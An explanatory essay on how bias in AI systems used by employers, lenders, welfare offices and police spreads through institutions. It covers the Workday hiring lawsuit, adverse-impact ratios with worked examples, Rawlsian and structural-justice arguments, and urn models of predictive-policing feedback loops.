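# How bias in AI systems spreads through social institutions, and what that means for fairness priorities

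## What it means for AI to be built into an institution

Employers, lenders, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to hire, who gets a loan, which patient to treat first and whose benefit claim to investigate. This software can treat some groups worse than others without good reason, which researchers call algorithmic bias. Once an institution uses the software routinely, people encounter the bias in their ordinary dealings with the institution, and they often can't use a different one. Some writers on AI ethics argue that fairness work should therefore prioritize the places where such bias does the most harm.

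A lawsuit against the software company Workday shows what hiring through screening software can be like for an applicant. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree and years of work in IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's tools, and that all of them rejected him. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an order of the United States District Court, N.D. California, sets out his account. He would see a job on a site such as LinkedIn, click through to a Workday page on the employer's website, create an account and upload his résumé. Many employers also required him to take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. He applied for one job, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

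These are allegations, which Judge Rita Lin had to take as true in July 2024 when deciding whether the case could go on. She let the claims about unequal effects by race, age and disability proceed and dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. Workday disputes the remaining claims. It told the court on November 10, 2026 that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The next hearing is on March 9, 2027.

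The arrangement is common, whatever the court decides. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied one vendor, pymetrics, whose models screened applicants for 156 employers. If Mobley's account is right, his hundred applications to separate companies were not independent chances at a job.

### Terms

A bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups or individuals that the purpose of the decision does not justify. A tool that misreads one résumé in fifty at random is inaccurate rather than biased, because its errors are not systematic. The definition includes purpose because some differences are justified. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that it may make sense for a hiring model's predictions to be independent of gender, while in medicine gender can matter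 for understanding a patient's symptoms. Considering purpose also makes bias partly a moral notion, since somebody has to decide what a decision is for and what that justifies. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a looser definition, which includes any disparate performance or outcome based on race, gender or another attribute. That is easier to measure, but it would call both the sensible medical model and the unfair hiring model biased.

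Bias can occur without anyone being prejudiced. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person worse because of a characteristic such as age or race. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The workbook's example is a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers.

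An institution is an organisation, or several working under common rules, that routinely makes decisions about people, such as an employer, a bank, a hospital or a welfare office. Institutions were biased long before they had computers. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) describes institutional bias as a tendency of an institution's procedures and practices to advantage some groups and disadvantage others, which can happen simply because most people in the institution follow the existing norms.

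An AI system is embedded in an institution when the institution routinely relies on it in making decisions. For example, an employer has embedded a model if its recruiters open only the applications that the model ranks near the top, but not if a recruiter once asks a chatbot to tidy up a job advertisement. Judge Lin made a similar distinction when she noted the allegation that Workday's software does more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way" and is "participating in the decision-making process" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*).

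Whether an AI product is embedded in an institution depends on how the institution uses it, so the same product can be embedded at one customer and idle at another. Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features for itself. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's filing, 112 of the employers that appear in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled such a feature and nearly 500 had not.

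The thing to examine is usually a deployment context, meaning a particular institution's use of a system on particular people. Suresh and Guttag distinguish the development population, whose data were used to build and test a model, from the use population, on whom the model is used. Data that represent Boston well may represent Indianapolis badly, and a vendor's test results apply to a new customer only to the extent that the two populations are alike. A social domain is a much broader area of life, such as employment, credit, health, welfare or policing, and contains many deployment contexts with very different stakes. For example, a hospital might use one model to send appointment reminders and another to decide who sees a specialist.

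### Where a bias comes from and what it does

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three categories by origin, which researchers still use. As Birhane describes them in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use.

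If an employer trains a model on managers' ratings of past candidates, and those managers underrated women, the model will too. This is preexisting bias. Suresh and Guttag use a similar case to show why more data sometimes does not help. An engineer adds many more women to the data but gets the same result, because their ratings come from the same source. Technical bias can arise when developers fit a single model to all patients even though a disease progresses differently in men and women. The model then serves one sex worse, even if the developers hold no prejudice. Emergent bias appears only once the system is in use, for instance when a judge interprets a risk score in a way its designers did not plan for.

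*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) applies the scheme to machine learning and adds the complication that some systems update themselves from people's responses, such as clicks and likes. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs influence the responses that later adjust it, and a small bias can grow. Testing the model before launch will generally miss biases of this kind, which is a large part of why institutions need separate study.

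Suresh and Guttag, following Solon Barocas and colleagues, call harm allocative when a group is denied opportunities or resources, and representational when a system diminishes an identity. They cite a search engine that disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records in searches for African American names. The stereotype would do representational harm even if no lender noticed it, and the harm would also be allocative if it led lenders to turn down Black loan applicants. Leslie and colleagues treat degrading someone's identity as a form of discriminatory harassment, and consider how a public-service chatbot built on internet text might do this. Most mathematical definitions of fairness cover the denial of resources but not demeaning treatment.

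Some scholars object to the word "bias" altogether. As Birhane describes their criticism, the term leaves out power asymmetries and structural injustice, and is so abstract that harm can look like an accidental side effect. The objection has merit, because police could use a facial recognition system that works equally well on every face to watch poor neighbourhoods more closely, and comparing error rates would not reveal this. Finding no bias in a system therefore does not settle whether an institution should use it at all.

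### Selection rates and adverse impact

For withheld opportunities, US employment guidance supplies the best-known measure. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable outcome. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{g'}}$$

Here $s_g$ is the selection rate of the group in question and $s_{g'}$ that of the most selected group. Adverse impact, as Bommasani and colleagues apply the guidance, requires a ratio below 0.8 (hence the name "four-fifths rule") and also a gap too large to put down to chance. For the latter they compute

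$$z = (s_{g'} - s_g)\,\sqrt{\frac{n_g\, n_{g'}}{p\,(1-p)\,(n_g + n_{g'})}}$$

where $n_g$ and $n_{g'}$ are the numbers of applicants and $p$ is the selection rate of the two groups pooled. The gap is statistically significant if $z$ is at least 1.96.

Suppose 200 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and the software recommends 120 from A and 45 from B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so B's impact ratio is 0.75. The pooled rate is 165/300, or 0.55, and $z$ is about 2.46, which is high enough for the test to indicate adverse impact. If the numbers were a fifth as large, with 24 of 40 recommended from A and 9 of 20 from B, the ratio would still be 0.75, but $z$ would be about 1.10, too low to indicate adverse impact.

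The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows exceptions to the formula. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged applicants of one race, sex or ethnic group. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The impact ratio also depends on which applicants are counted together. Suppose a vendor's software recommends 80% of men and 40% of women for one job, and the reverse for another, with equal numbers applying. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but when the two are pooled, both sexes have a selection rate of 60% and the ratio is a perfect 1. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure each position separately.

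The test's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines behind it are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes, and employers can still be liable for unequal effects. But the federal personnel office has since removed the guidelines from its own regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, projected a final rule for November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines.

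An impact ratio of 0.75 represents the same gap whether or not an agency may act on it. The guidelines never treated a low ratio as proof of bias in the sense defined above, because an employer could answer it by showing that the selection procedure was job-related and necessary to the business.

### The argument in premises

The case for putting institutions first can be laid out in five steps.

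1. Institutions come to depend on AI systems for routine decisions. (Empirical.)
2. People cannot easily avoid those institutions. (Empirical, except for the word "easily".)
3. The systems' biases therefore become features of the institutions. (Empirical.)
4. A bias in an institution that people cannot avoid has a stronger claim on attention than an equal bias in a product they can put down. (Moral.)
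5. So fairness work should be ranked by institutional effect as well as by model error. (Moral, and the conclusion.)

The fourth step of this argument is easy to leave out, but without it no ranking follows from the facts. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Seth Lazar have given reasons to accept something like this step.

There is decent evidence that institutions use these systems widely. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, and Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. This doesn't show that institutions depend on the systems, since an employer can pay for a ranking and ignore it. How far people can avoid an institution also varies by domain. A job applicant can skip any one employer, though hardly all of them, while someone claiming benefits usually has one office to deal with. Deciding whether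 people can "easily" avoid an institution requires a judgement about how much trouble they should have to go to.

The weak point is the inference in step 3. Dependence on the software can let bias into the institution's decisions, but staff may override the software, or a later stage of the process may cancel the bias's effect. Being unable to leave makes any bias in those decisions worse for people, but it doesn't show that the decisions are biased.

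The conclusion matters because ranking by model error and ranking by institutional effect can produce different priorities. For example, a photo app might mislabel women ten percentage points more often than men, while a screening tool selects women three points less often. The app ranks first by model error, but if a hundred employers rely on the screening tool, the tool may well rank first by institutional effect. Model error stays in the ranking because it is often the earliest warning available and usually the easiest to get.

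### Six routes by which a bias can spread

- Direct decisions: the system's output settles the case, or nearly does, as when software turns down an applicant whose file no recruiter has opened.
- Staff who learn from the system: people who work with its recommendations pick up the pattern and apply it in cases they decide alone.
- Records reused as data: the institution files the biased decisions and later trains or updates a model on them.
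- Shared vendors: several institutions buy from one supplier, so a person meets the same bias at each of them.
- Changed behaviour of those judged: people who expect a rejection stop applying, or reshape themselves to suit the system.
- Reorganised procedures: the institution rebuilds its forms, data collection and staffing around what the system can process.

Each route by which bias spreads needs its own evidence. Outcome records can show bias passing through direct decisions. To find out whether staff have learned the bias, a researcher has to observe their decisions after the system is removed. Leslie and colleagues list over-reliance among the biases that arise when an organisation puts a system into use, but staff who defer to a system have not necessarily learned anything from it. Studying the reuse of records requires tracing where training data come from. Ntoutsi and colleagues point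 to drug arrests, where the over-representation of Black people in police records can feed a cycle of further disadvantage. Studying the effect of shared vendors requires data that follow the same applicant across firms, which a study inside a single employer cannot supply.

Changed behaviour is especially hard to study because people who never apply leave no record. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that repeated rejection may drive some applicants out of the labour force, though their data do not test this. The impact ratio can even improve when this happens. In the worked example, 55 of the 100 applicants from group B failed. If 25 of those 55 had given up before applying, B's selection rate would be 45 out of 75, or 60%, and its impact ratio would be a perfect 1. On reorganised procedures, Ntoutsi and colleagues argue that algorithmic systems encourage institutions to collect data in particular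 ways, including through tracking and surveillance. They also concede that nobody yet understands well how algorithms and institutions shape each other.

An institution may have been more biased before it adopted the software. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. Probably only some of those firms used screening software, so the figure does not isolate human prejudice, but it does show that low bias before adoption cannot be assumed. If recruiters working alone produced an impact ratio of 0.65 and the software raises it to 0.75, the employer still falls short of the four-fifths threshold, but the disadvantaged group fares better relative to the other group than it did before. An auditor who finds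 0.75 without knowing the earlier figure cannot tell whether the software introduced the bias or reduced it.

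## Philosophical arguments for treating AI as part of the structure of society

An employer whose screening software raises the impact ratio from 0.65 to 0.75 has improved on its recruiters. The applicants who still lose out may have a complaint, depending on what the employer or society owes them. Several philosophers argue that AI is now part of the structure of society, and that people are therefore owed more than an improvement on past practice. Their arguments are the main support for the moral premise that bias in an institution people can't avoid deserves more attention than equal bias elsewhere.

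### Gabriel's argument from Rawls

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) still dominates the subject, applied his principles of justice to the basic structure of society rather than to every part of life. By basic structure he meant the major institutions that together distribute rights, duties and advantages. His examples were the constitution, property law, the organisation of the economy and the family. People may pursue their own aims within the rules these institutions set. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, counts only three mentions of technology in Rawls's book.

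Gabriel begins by arguing that the basic structure consists of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology together produce a stable way of doing things. A welfare office, for instance, has caseworkers, rules, forms, databases and eligibility software, and new software can change how the caseworkers behave.

AI now shapes many of these systems. Courts consult risk scores on bail and parole, welfare agencies use algorithms to decide who is eligible, and lenders use them to set terms. Gabriel borrows an illustration from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, which contrasts credit scoring with an engineer's study of a bridge. Studying the bridge does not change it, but when a scoring system labels a borrower a risk and the lender charges more as a result, the borrower becomes more likely to default.

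This influence alone doesn't show that principles of justice apply to AI, so Gabriel takes two tests from Rawls. One concerns background justice. Even if every contract is fair when people sign it, the results can add up over time until some people are so poor that they must accept whatever terms the rich offer, and their consent then means little. Institutions have to keep correcting this drift. Gabriel argues that software now does part of that correction, or undoes it, because it bases people's future opportunities on their past choices. For example, a missed payment can lower a person's credit score, which makes their next loan more expensive.

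The other test is whether a practice has a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's chances in life. Software that can end someone's food subsidy or keep them in jail meets this test.

Gabriel does not say whether a practice must pass both tests. This matters for search engines and recommendation systems, which deeply affect what people believe but are less obviously connected to background justice. Gabriel calls the case for extending the principles to these systems "somewhat inconclusive", which suggests that a profound effect alone is not enough. Their developers would still have what Gabriel calls "duties of deployment" to support just institutions and not to subvert them.

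### What institutions would owe people

If the argument works, institutions that use AI must be able to justify that use publicly, in terms that people with different moral outlooks could accept. Rawls called this publicity. A court could not defend a bail algorithm merely by saying that it saves money. Gabriel infers that developers should test their systems before release and explain the results in ordinary language. On this view, an opaque hiring model would be troubling even if it were accurate.

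Rawls's basic liberties include the protections of the rule of law, which requires officials to apply rules impartially. Racial prejudice among officials violates this requirement, and Gabriel sees no reason to excuse the same bias in software. Software's errors may even be worse, since it could do better than people. Gabriel also suggests adding a right to privacy to Rawls's list, because AI makes surveillance and manipulation much easier.

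Fair equality of opportunity requires that people of similar ability have roughly similar prospects whatever their race, sex or class. A hiring model that is given no data on applicants' class but scores them higher for unpaid internships would fall short, even if it applied the same criteria to everyone, because poorer applicants can seldom afford to take such internships. Designers might therefore have to correct for disadvantages that arose elsewhere, as well as avoid adding new ones.

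Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. Suppose a welfare office pays 60% of its poorest claimants on time. A new model that lowers this to 55% fails this test, however much money it saves. One that raises it to 70% does better, but Gabriel would also ask whether another feasible design could have reached 80%. By that standard, the employer who moved from 0.65 to 0.75 must show more than an improvement on its old recruiters. A government also cannot let software produce any inequality whatsoever and compensate the losers later, because cash cannot restore some of what they lose, such as self-respect.

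These demands can conflict, as Gabriel admits. An employer that lowers the cut-off score for a disadvantaged group brings the groups' outcomes closer together but treats individuals with the same score differently.

### Lazar on power inside relationships

Gabriel's tests fit social media feeds, search engines and AI assistants awkwardly, partly because these systems mostly don't decide applications. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) gives a different reason for treating them as political. Social relations consist of people communicating and interacting, so when people do this through software, the software is part of the relation and doesn't just affect it from outside. Lazar calls such software an algorithmic intermediary, and the network of relations that run through these intermediaries the Algorithmic City.

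Lazar compares the usual power of law to a river's banks, which confine the water but let it flow, and an intermediary's power to the bonds between the water molecules. A driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, but users of Meta's virtual world Horizons cannot grope one another's avatars, because the company removed the option of entering another avatar's personal space.

The companies that run intermediaries have power over their users because they can promote, demote or ban them. They also affect how much power users have over each other, for example by making harassment easy or hard. Over time, this reshapes markets, friendships and politics.

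Bias can enter without any institution rejecting anyone. If a job site showed well-paid jobs to men more often than to women, it would influence who applied to which employer, even though an employer's own selection rates might look perfectly fair.

Lazar extends the argument to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers say that training these assistants to refuse certain requests aligns them with human values. Lazar replies that the training really governs the users, since it takes options away from them. In one method, a model ranks possible answers against written principles. The principles overlap and conflict, so the model does much of the interpreting itself, and to that extent it exercises power too. Assistants also draft and summarise what people say to each other. An assistant that garbled messages from people writing in a second language would disadvantage them in every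 exchange it handled.

Lazar's account of the Algorithmic City expressly excludes tools that only inform a human decision, such as the risk scores that judges consult and the analytics that welfare agencies use. It therefore excludes many of Gabriel's central examples. It probably covers a hiring portal like Workday's, because applicants reach employers through it.

Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, doubts that this kind of power is as new as Lazar claims. Law also works by leaving options out. American women could not have credit in their own names until 1974, and no one needed to threaten them with a penalty because the option did not exist for them. Jørgensen would start by asking what options the people under this power need to avoid oppression. That approach also identifies injustices that arise when nobody in particular is governing.

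Lazar's best answer is that someone controls an intermediary to a degree that no one controls a language or a set of customs. For example, Mark Zuckerberg could decide to change Facebook's News Feed so that polarising political posts spread less, and the change reached a huge number of people. Critics therefore know whom to hold responsible, even if Jørgensen is right about the history. This control also makes platforms easier to reform than most social structures.

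### Young and the fair loan

Jørgensen's advice to begin with the governed draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young. Young used the term structural injustice for unjust disadvantage that many people produce by following ordinary rules, with no single wrongdoer. In her example, a woman named Sandy becomes homeless even though no landlord mistreats her and no law discriminates against her. She cannot afford the rent and deposit on a home that suits her children and her commute.

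*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) adds an algorithm to a similar story. Mandy is a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her in order to renovate and raise the rent, and she cannot afford anywhere else. She applies for a loan from a bank that assesses applicants with an algorithm supplied by the same company, which has made it satisfy a fairness metric in response to public pressure. Mandy gets the maximum loan, and the company announces that it has "operationalized social justice". But she still cannot afford the rent, and she will probably fall into debt.

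The metric measures only how loans were distributed, and nothing went wrong there. Kasirzadeh calls this a local test because it assesses only what one algorithm allocates, which leaves out why Mandy needed to borrow.

One could object that the story is loaded, because Mandy, unlike Sandy, has a powerful company to blame, and because hardly anyone thinks a fair loan model will fix a housing market. But institutions do present a passed fairness test as proof of justice, as the company does in its press release, and people may then stop asking about what the test doesn't cover. Kasirzadeh doesn't want to abolish such tests, and treats distributive and structural justice as complements.

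Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, use real examples from health care to argue for treating AI as part of the structure of society. They redefine AI bias as what happens when AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. This definition is broader than a systematic difference in how a model treats people. For example, rich hospitals might use a diagnostic model to assist their doctors, while poor hospitals relied on it because they had too few doctors. The gap in care could then widen even if the model were equally accurate for everyone.

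Some of the inequality arises before a model exists. Lin and Chen cite a finding that US research funding per patient is 3.4 times higher for cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, than for sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. If a model is never built because of a lack of funding, comparing error rates cannot reveal its absence.

A structural view can also change technical choices. Patients from underserved groups report more knee pain than doctors' readings of their X-rays would predict. Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model on patients' reports of their pain instead of doctors' diagnoses. According to Lin and Chen, the model explained much more of the extra pain than the doctors' readings did. The X-rays contained information that was not captured by the standard clinical guidelines, which were based mostly on white British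 patients.

### Who is responsible when no one is to blame

Blame normally requires that a person controlled what happened and knew what they were doing. Lin and Chen argue that AI development often meets neither condition, because many people and technologies contribute to a system and even its engineers may be unable to explain its outputs. Lin and Chen instead use Young's social connection model, which holds that anyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can fulfill it only by acting together. For AI bias, it falls on nearly everyone, including chief executives, engineers, governments and ordinary users.

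A duty that nearly everyone shares is easy for each person to ignore, and Lin and Chen acknowledge that some critics find Young's account too vague or too reluctant to blame. Part of the answer is that Young meant the account to supplement ordinary liability, so a company that hides a known defect is still to blame. Young also held that responsibility varies with a person's power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others. A vendor's directors would have to do far more than a rejected applicant, who might contribute by explaining how the system affected them. These factors help rank people's responsibilities but don't settle how much any one person must do.

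### Narayanan's criticism of the discrimination frame

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, makes a related complaint in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that researchers have concentrated too much on how a system treats groups relative to each other.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that the investigation had found no racial gap. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not yet committed, based on scores that are hard to challenge. People disagree about whether this is just, and comparing racial groups will not resolve that disagreement.

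Some hiring tools score applicants on recorded video interviews, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists tested a video tool called Retorio, it scored the same interview much higher if they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A tool like this could be equally useless for every group and pass a bias audit. Narayanan adds that employers mainly use such screening for poorly paid work, such as retail and call centres, so the indignity falls on people with lower incomes. The usual fairness metrics don't capture this because each measures a single system.

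Narayanan thinks that employers buy these products partly to avoid admitting that their hiring processes are broken. Making the software fair is then "a bandage for a bandage". In other cases, the underlying problem is that people cannot get an explanation or appeal a decision, or that the public disagrees about how much inequality to correct. In 2016, for instance, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan thinks that how far a company should make up for centuries of segregation is a question for democratic politics, and that scholars cannot settle it with a formula.

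Narayanan wants researchers to study the whole "algorithmic bureaucracy", including the officials who use the software, the policies they follow and the people they judge. This is a good reason to look beyond discrimination, but not to stop measuring it. Narayanan credits the fairness movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women. Narayanan also concedes that it is hard to test whether small repairs delay larger reforms.

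### The argument from bottlenecks

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) offers a more practical way to decide which systems matter. It adapts the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow places people must get through to reach opportunities.

The theory builds on a thought experiment by Bernard Williams. In a society of warriors and non-warriors, the warriors have all the wealth and esteem, and everyone takes the same test at sixteen to become a warrior. Warriors' children usually win because they have had better food and training. If the society raised every child in a warrior academy from birth, the contest would be fair, but a child with a gift for music or scholarship would still have no opportunity to pursue it. Fishkin concludes that people need a variety of opportunities, as well as an equal chance at each.

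A bottleneck's severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects (its pervasiveness) and whether it is an absolute bar or only a preference (its strictness). The warrior test is as severe as possible on both counts. Jain and colleagues worry that résumé screening is becoming a similar bottleneck, citing a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same service.

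Bottlenecks also differ in legitimacy, which is how well an institution can justify them. Jain and colleagues accept that illegitimacy can be reason enough to intervene, but they give priority to severity, so even an accurate and well-justified algorithm is a problem if it closes most paths to the same people. Coauthor Kathleen Creel has argued elsewhere that such systemic rejection is unfair even when overall accuracy is high.

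This priority looks wrong for some strict tests. Few patients would want a medical board to make its surgical exam easier to expand opportunity. Jain and colleagues could answer that the exam is strict but not very pervasive, since someone who fails it can still become a teacher or an engineer. If every employer required the surgical exam, its severity would increase and the case for loosening it would be stronger.

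Jain and colleagues argue that many kinds of people should have several chances at things they value. Having more algorithms, or more varied models, criteria and decision-makers, is useful only as a means to that. Ten vendors with ten different models would achieve little if all ten rejected the same people. In principle, one algorithm could be enough. Jain and colleagues imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year.

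### Does an institution's tool become part of the basic structure?

A tool does not become part of the basic structure of society just because a major institution uses it. Courts use printers as well as risk scores, and no one thinks that principles of justice apply to printers.

Gabriel would reply that AI changes how the institution distributes benefits and burdens. One test is whether replacing the tool with another product that does the same job could change that distribution. A new printer would not change who is jailed, but a new risk model might. It seems right that, by this test, even a reminder service could count if people who missed its messages then missed their hearings and were liable to arrest. The test also implies that the principles apply to an institution's use of a product, not to the product itself.

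Whether private employers belong to the basic structure is less clear. Rawls's list includes the organisation of the economy, but a single shop's hiring is a very small part of that, and Gabriel gives no threshold for inclusion. The idea of severity can help to supply one, because the case for treating a screening tool as part of the basic structure gets stronger as more employers rely on it and fewer jobs remain for the people it rejects.

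### Do fair models add up to a fair society?

Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, objects to how AI researchers use Rawls. Rawls wrote about constitutions and similar institutions, and Silva thinks it is too big a jump to apply his principles directly to a model's outputs. The "worst off" in the difference principle are the people with the least income or wealth, rather than a racial or gender group. Silva also argues that Rawls's theory could permit a society to leave a particular form of racism unaddressed if removing it would set back progress towards a just society as a whole. Silva thinks Young's theory, which begins with how groups come to dominate others, is a better guide.

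The objection is weaker against Gabriel than against some engineers. Gabriel opposes racial and sexual bias mainly on the grounds of basic liberties and fair opportunity, which are both part of Rawls's conception of a just society. A welfare office that discriminates falls short of that conception, so there is at least a presumption in favour of correcting the discrimination. Silva also credits Gabriel with arguing that AI is part of the basic structure, rather than assuming it as others do.

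The engineers in trouble are those who program a model to do the best it can for its worst-off group and expect justice to follow. Suppose a training agency and a housing office each choose between two models, and that one can add up the benefits:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Training agency, model 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Training agency, model 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Housing office, model 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Housing office, model 2 | 2 | 2 |

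If each office looks only at its own worst-off group, it will choose model 2, which gives that group 2 instead of 1. Each group then ends up with a total of 4, when it would have had 7 if both offices had chosen model 1. Each office's choice helps its own worst-off group, but the two choices combined leave every group worse off.

Equal selection rates at each employer don't guarantee equal rates overall, either. Suppose one employer accepts 80% of applicants and another accepts 20%, and both treat men and women alike. Of 100 men, 75 apply to the first employer and 25 to the second, so 65 get jobs. Of 100 women, 25 apply to the first and 75 to the second, so 35 get jobs. Each employer has an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio across both is about 0.54. The gap comes from whatever led men and women to apply to different employers, which is the sort of thing Young wanted people to examine.

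Defenders of local tests can reply that testing has to start somewhere, and that an employer can check its own model but not the whole labour market. This is reasonable if they treat a failed test as a reason to investigate and accept that a pass provides little information about how the model combines with everything else in people's lives. Local and social results are most similar where one institution controls nearly all of some good, as a national benefits office does, though even there a claimant's position also depends on rents and wages.

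### What each view would put first

Suppose a city can afford to investigate one AI system this year. It could choose the benefits office's eligibility model, a résumé screener that most local employers use, a platform where residents find work and rooms, or a bank's loan model that passes its fairness tests while rents rise.

Under Gabriel's use of the difference principle, the benefits office would probably come first, because its claimants are the worst off. Jain and colleagues would look for the narrowest bottleneck, which is likely to be the screener. Lazar's argument supports starting with the platform if its owner can change how people deal with each other without being accountable to them. Kasirzadeh, like Lin and Chen, might start outside the models, asking why rents are climbing and who has the power to change that, and might conclude that more work on the loan model is a distraction.

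The choices sometimes coincide. If the benefits office is its claimants' only source of income and offers no appeal, it is a severe bottleneck, an unaccountable power and a threat to the worst off. The choices differ for a screener that keeps middle-class graduates out of most good jobs. Jain and colleagues would rank it high, but it would rank lower under the difference principle because those graduates are far from the worst off.

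## Mathematical models of how a bias spreads

An AI system's bias can fade, persist or grow once an institution relies on the system. Researchers study which of these will happen using mathematical models that simplify the institution enough to calculate its long-run behavior.

### A police department that learns from its own patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where officers should patrol. The officers record the crimes they find there, and the software learns from the new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback loop as an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory.

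Suppose a police department has one officer to patrol two areas, North and South. It keeps an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in North and a black ball for each in South. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose also that crime is equally common in the two areas, so that a visit to either has a 10% chance of finding one. The records, however, start with 60 crimes in North and 40 in South, perhaps because police used to patrol North more heavily. The officer now goes to North 60% of the time, so the next crime on record has a 60% chance of coming from there. North's expected share of the records after that crime is

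$$0.6 \times \frac{61}{101} + 0.4 \times \frac{60}{101} = 0.6$$

The same calculation works at every later step, so North's expected share stays at 60%, although the right answer is 50%. In any one city, the share will fluctuate a little before settling. Ensign and colleagues show that it settles at a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting records, not on the true crime rate. Here the distribution has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about five percentage points. After decades of patrols, the records could still fail to show that the areas are alike, because they mostly reflect where the officer went. If the officer chose an area by tossing a coin each time, the records would approach an even split.

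The result changes if the crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in North and 11% in South. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would put the officer in South about 52% of the time. But they prove that South's share of patrols approaches 100%, whatever the starting records. A visit to South is slightly more likely to add a ball, which makes the next visit to South more likely, and this advantage compounds. The old bias against North disappears, but the officer ends up almost never visiting an area with nearly half the crime.

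The proof does not show how long this takes. A rough calculation that ignores chance suggests that, starting from 60/40, the officer would need about 65,000 visits just to reach an even split. "Runaway" is therefore misleading when the areas have nearly equal rates. The drift is faster if the gap between the rates is wider, if patrols find more crimes or if the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime, using estimates of actual drug use and gradually dropping old records. Proportional policing would have sent 57% of patrols to the area with more drug crime, but the simulated department moved towards sending all of them there.

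Real departments also record crimes that residents report, and these reports don't depend on where officers patrol. If the software gives them the same weight as officers' discoveries, the formula in the paper implies that the busier Oakland area would get about 60% of patrols, close to the correct share. This assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely to report crime, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area.

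Their correction is simple. When an officer finds a crime, the department adds it to the software's data only with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to the *other* area. In the first example, it would keep 40% of the crimes found in North and 60% of those found in South. The chance that a day adds a ball is then

$$\text{North: } 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.024 \qquad \text{South: } 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.024$$

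The two areas gain records at the same rate, so the shares move towards 50/50. If South's crime rate were 11%, its figure would be 0.0264 and the shares would approach the correct ratio of 10 to 11. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. The department needs to change only the data it supplies, not the software. When Ensign and colleagues tested this correction in simulation on PredPol, a commercial system, its predictions still fluctuated, but around the correct split.

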